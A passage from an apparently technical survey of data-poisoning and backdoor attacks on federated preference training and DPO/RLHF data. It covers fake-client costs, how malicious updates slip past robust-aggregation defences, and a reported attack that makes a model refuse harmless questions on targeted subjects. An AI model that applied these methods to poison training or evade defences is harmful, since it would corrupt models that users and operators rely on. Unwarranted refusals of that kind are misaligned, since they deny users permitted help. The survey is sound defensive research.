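Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when clients' data differ. The digit results support this better than the photo results, where the median lost less than a point (71.7% to 71.0%) in the same setting. But the clients' data differed only in that some had more of certain digits. All clients still labelled a seven as a seven, so clients with opposite preferences should be a harder case.

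FLTrust did best against manipulated updates on both data sets. The server trains on its own small, clean data set and weights each client by how closely its update points in the same direction as the server's. Updates that point the opposite way get zero weight. In the example of seven clients against three, a server whose own data favoured formal answers would give the three warm users no weight. FLTrust is therefore close to a worst case for an honest minority, despite its good results on digits.

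Fine-tuning on clean data has the same drawback. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke 13 existing defences against backdoors with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and sometimes with just one. They argue that robust aggregation and fine-tuning complement each other, because robust aggregation catches updates that deviate a lot, while fine-tuning the combined model on clean data removes the effects of small deviations. Their best combinations withstood every attack they tried, even when the attacker knew the defence and all the honest updates. The test was demanding, but it again used tasks with correct answers. The server needed about 2,000 clean examples, or 4% of the training data. With preferences, somebody has to decide whose choices count as clean, and fine-tuning on the majority's choices would weaken what the model has learned about the minority's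 tastes along with any backdoor.

In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that needs no clean data. The server finds the client update furthest from the extremes, adds several copies of it to the pool, and takes the median or trimmed mean. The copies make the pool more uniform, so attackers have less variation to hide in. This works well if the differences between clients are a nuisance, but in preference training those differences are often what the system is supposed to learn.

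### Refusals from one or two clients in ten

The closest federated test to a chatbot trained on preferences is in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025). The attacker makes a model refuse harmless questions about a chosen subject while it answers everything else normally. Ten clients trained adapters for Llama-2-7B over 30 rounds. Each client had 500 examples, mostly instructions with good answers, plus a few refusals of dangerous requests. This is instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers and uses no preference pairs.

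When 10% of clients were malicious, the shared model refused an average of 58.75% of questions on the targeted subjects (men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers). When the malicious clients also altered their training procedure, it refused 66.25%. Refusals on unrelated subjects stayed below 10% and the model's general helpfulness score hardly changed, so an operator who tested only general quality would probably have missed the attack.

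Al Mamun and colleagues then made two of ten clients malicious and tested four defences. The table shows the refusal rate, in percent, for questions about the Democratic Party.

| Defence | False data only | Altered training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 98 |
| Multi-Krum | 92 | 96 |
| FreqFed | 94 | 97 |
| Mesas | 93 | 96 |
| AlignIns | 91 | 94 |

All four defences look for updates that differ from the rest, judging by distance, frequency pattern, statistical tests or direction, but the malicious updates didn't stand out. In a measurement with Multi-Krum, they were closer to the previous round's shared model than the honest updates were. Al Mamun and colleagues explain that a model which already refuses dangerous requests needs only a small change to refuse other ones. The honest clients' data may also matter, because their general instructions probably included few questions about the party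 and so did little to counteract the refusals.

Defences work better against behaviour that does not appear in honest clients' data. In *SafeLM* (2026), which also covers federated language models, a backdoor with a fixed trigger worked 91.3% of the time with plain averaging, 23.4% with Krum and 6.8% with a median-based filter. Al Mamun and colleagues report that existing defences stop ordinary backdoors in their setting.

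The refusal attack has a close parallel in preference data. A client could mark a refusal as better than a helpful answer whenever the question is about one political party. But a user who wants the assistant to stay out of politics would honestly give some of the same labels, so the server would again face the problem of the seven and the three.

The test probably overstates what attackers could achieve with a few phones. All ten clients took part in every round, so the attackers could renew the effect in each of the 30 rounds. With thousands of phones, most would take part once or not at all.

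### Poisoned preferences on a central server

Research on centrally stored preference data shows that the amount of poison an attacker needs depends on the goal. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many pairs an attacker must add to make a learner adopt a complete policy of the attacker's choosing. Their attacker knows everything about the system and can write a pair of answers with any feature difference. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that even this attacker may need to add many pairs. Under attack, DPO tends to stay closer to its reference model than RLHF does, and this difference grows with the distance between the attacker's policy and the reference.

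Attackers with narrower goals need less poisoned data. PoisonBench, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, tests whether poisoned preference pairs can make a model mention a brand or a politician, or become less helpful when a trigger appears. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), the effect was log-linear in the share of poisoned data, and even small shares changed the models' behaviour. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that larger models were not inherently more resistant to backdoors planted through preference data.

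*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence based on the fixed gradient shift described above. If an attacker can flip at most K labels, the server deletes the K pairs whose answers differ most in their features, since flipping those labels would do the most damage. It doesn't try to identify the false labels. A softer version keeps every pair but gives less weight to those with larger feature differences.

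Their theorem gives a limit on how far the defended gradient can be from the clean one. The limit that can be computed from the pairs alone is

(s₁ + … + s_K)/N + K·s_(K+1)/N + K·s_(K+1)/(N − K)

where N is the number of pairs and s₁, s₂ and so on are the possible shifts in order of size. The first term by itself is already the worst case for ordinary DPO with no defence. So this limit can't show that deleting pairs helps, and Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank methods. In their experiments, deletion helped most when the false labels were concentrated on the high-impact pairs.

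The defence, which deletes pairs with very different answers, would be awkward to use in federated training. The server doesn't have the pairs, so it would have to rely on each phone to delete its own, and a malicious phone wouldn't. These pairs may also be the ones that show a user's taste most clearly, so deleting them could be a serious loss for someone with only 20 pairs.

### How many clients an attacker could control

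Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on poisoning assumes far too many attackers. Earlier work on untargeted attacks assumed that 20–50% of clients were malicious. For a keyboard like Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean controlling 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for up to 0.1% of clients to train on false data and up to 0.01% to send manipulated updates, which requires breaking into each device.

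At those levels, they call even plain averaging highly robust, but their own results for manipulated updates support this less well. On handwritten characters, false data from 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while manipulated updates from 0.01% lowered it to 73.4%. Their simulations had at most 34,000 clients, so 0.01% is no more than three or four clients. Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. With clipping or another robust rule, attacks from as many as 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point in most settings, and the more elaborate rules did no better than clipping.

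These estimates leave out fake clients, because Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system can recognize them. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) drops that assumption and prices fake clients at one dollar each. Against 3,400 honest clients and a server that clips updates, the results were:

| Fake clients | Share of all clients | Cost | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 | 5% | $179 | 1.4 points |
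| 378 | 10% | $378 | 3.7 points |
| 850 | 20% | $850 | 7.5 points |
| 1,458 | 30% | $1,458 | 17.0 points |

The disagreement is mostly about whether the operator can verify that each client is a real device with a real user. If it can't, the size of the service is the main protection. If fake clients cost a dollar each, adding enough of them to make up 30% of all clients would cost an attacker over $400 million in a system with a billion real users, but only about $4,300 in a new preference-training service with 10,000. Such a service could well have that few active clients, because few people rate answers.

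Shejwalkar and colleagues also studied only untargeted attacks. An attacker who wants to change how a reward model scores responses about one politician doesn't need to lower its overall accuracy. As with the local election, the attacker may need only enough clients to outnumber the few honest users who have preference pairs on the subject. Still, device checks seem the most promising defence for preference data, because they rely on evidence other than the user's opinions, so a user with rare tastes and a real phone would pass.

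### Groups, balanced sampling and private adapters

Nobody seems to have tested how the personalized systems in the earlier sections respond to attackers, but their designs suggest some answers.

Grouping clients concentrates attackers who give similar labels. Nine attackers would make up 17% of FedBiscuit's 53 clients, too few to control a single shared selector by numbers alone. If they are all placed in the group of 17, they are a majority there and can probably decide what its selector learns. That selector then decides the label whenever the other two disagree. Clients also report their own losses, so a malicious client could influence which group it joins.

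Group-balanced sampling, which FedGD uses to protect minorities, could also give attackers more influence. Suppose 36 honest clients form three groups of 12 and four attackers form a fourth. Each group gets a quarter of the final average, so the attackers' share rises from 10% to 25%, and each attacker counts three times as much as an honest client. With 4,000 clients instead of 40, four attackers who managed to form their own group would still get a quarter. Attackers could then have a large influence even if they made up only the tiny share of clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. The server could reduce the weight of very small groups, but that would also reduce the influence of honest users with rare tastes.

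Keeping some weights private limits what a malicious client can change. A FedPDPO client can change only a small adapter, but a pFedDPO client can still send changes to the whole base model.

A user's private adapter, or local fine-tuning, could in principle undo an attack on the shared weights, but only where her own pairs cover the subject. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that personalization can't repair a badly corrupted shared model. Al Mamun and colleagues' centralized tests suggest the same for narrow attacks. They started with a model trained to refuse questions on their four subjects, which it did about 90% of the time on average, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 passes, it still refused 26–27% of questions about men and the Democratic Party, and about 20% of those about gamers and lawyers. The user with 20 preference pairs would make far fewer passes through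 far less data. If none of her pairs were about the targeted subject, fine-tuning on her phone would probably leave most of the attack in place, and tests on her own pairs would not detect it.
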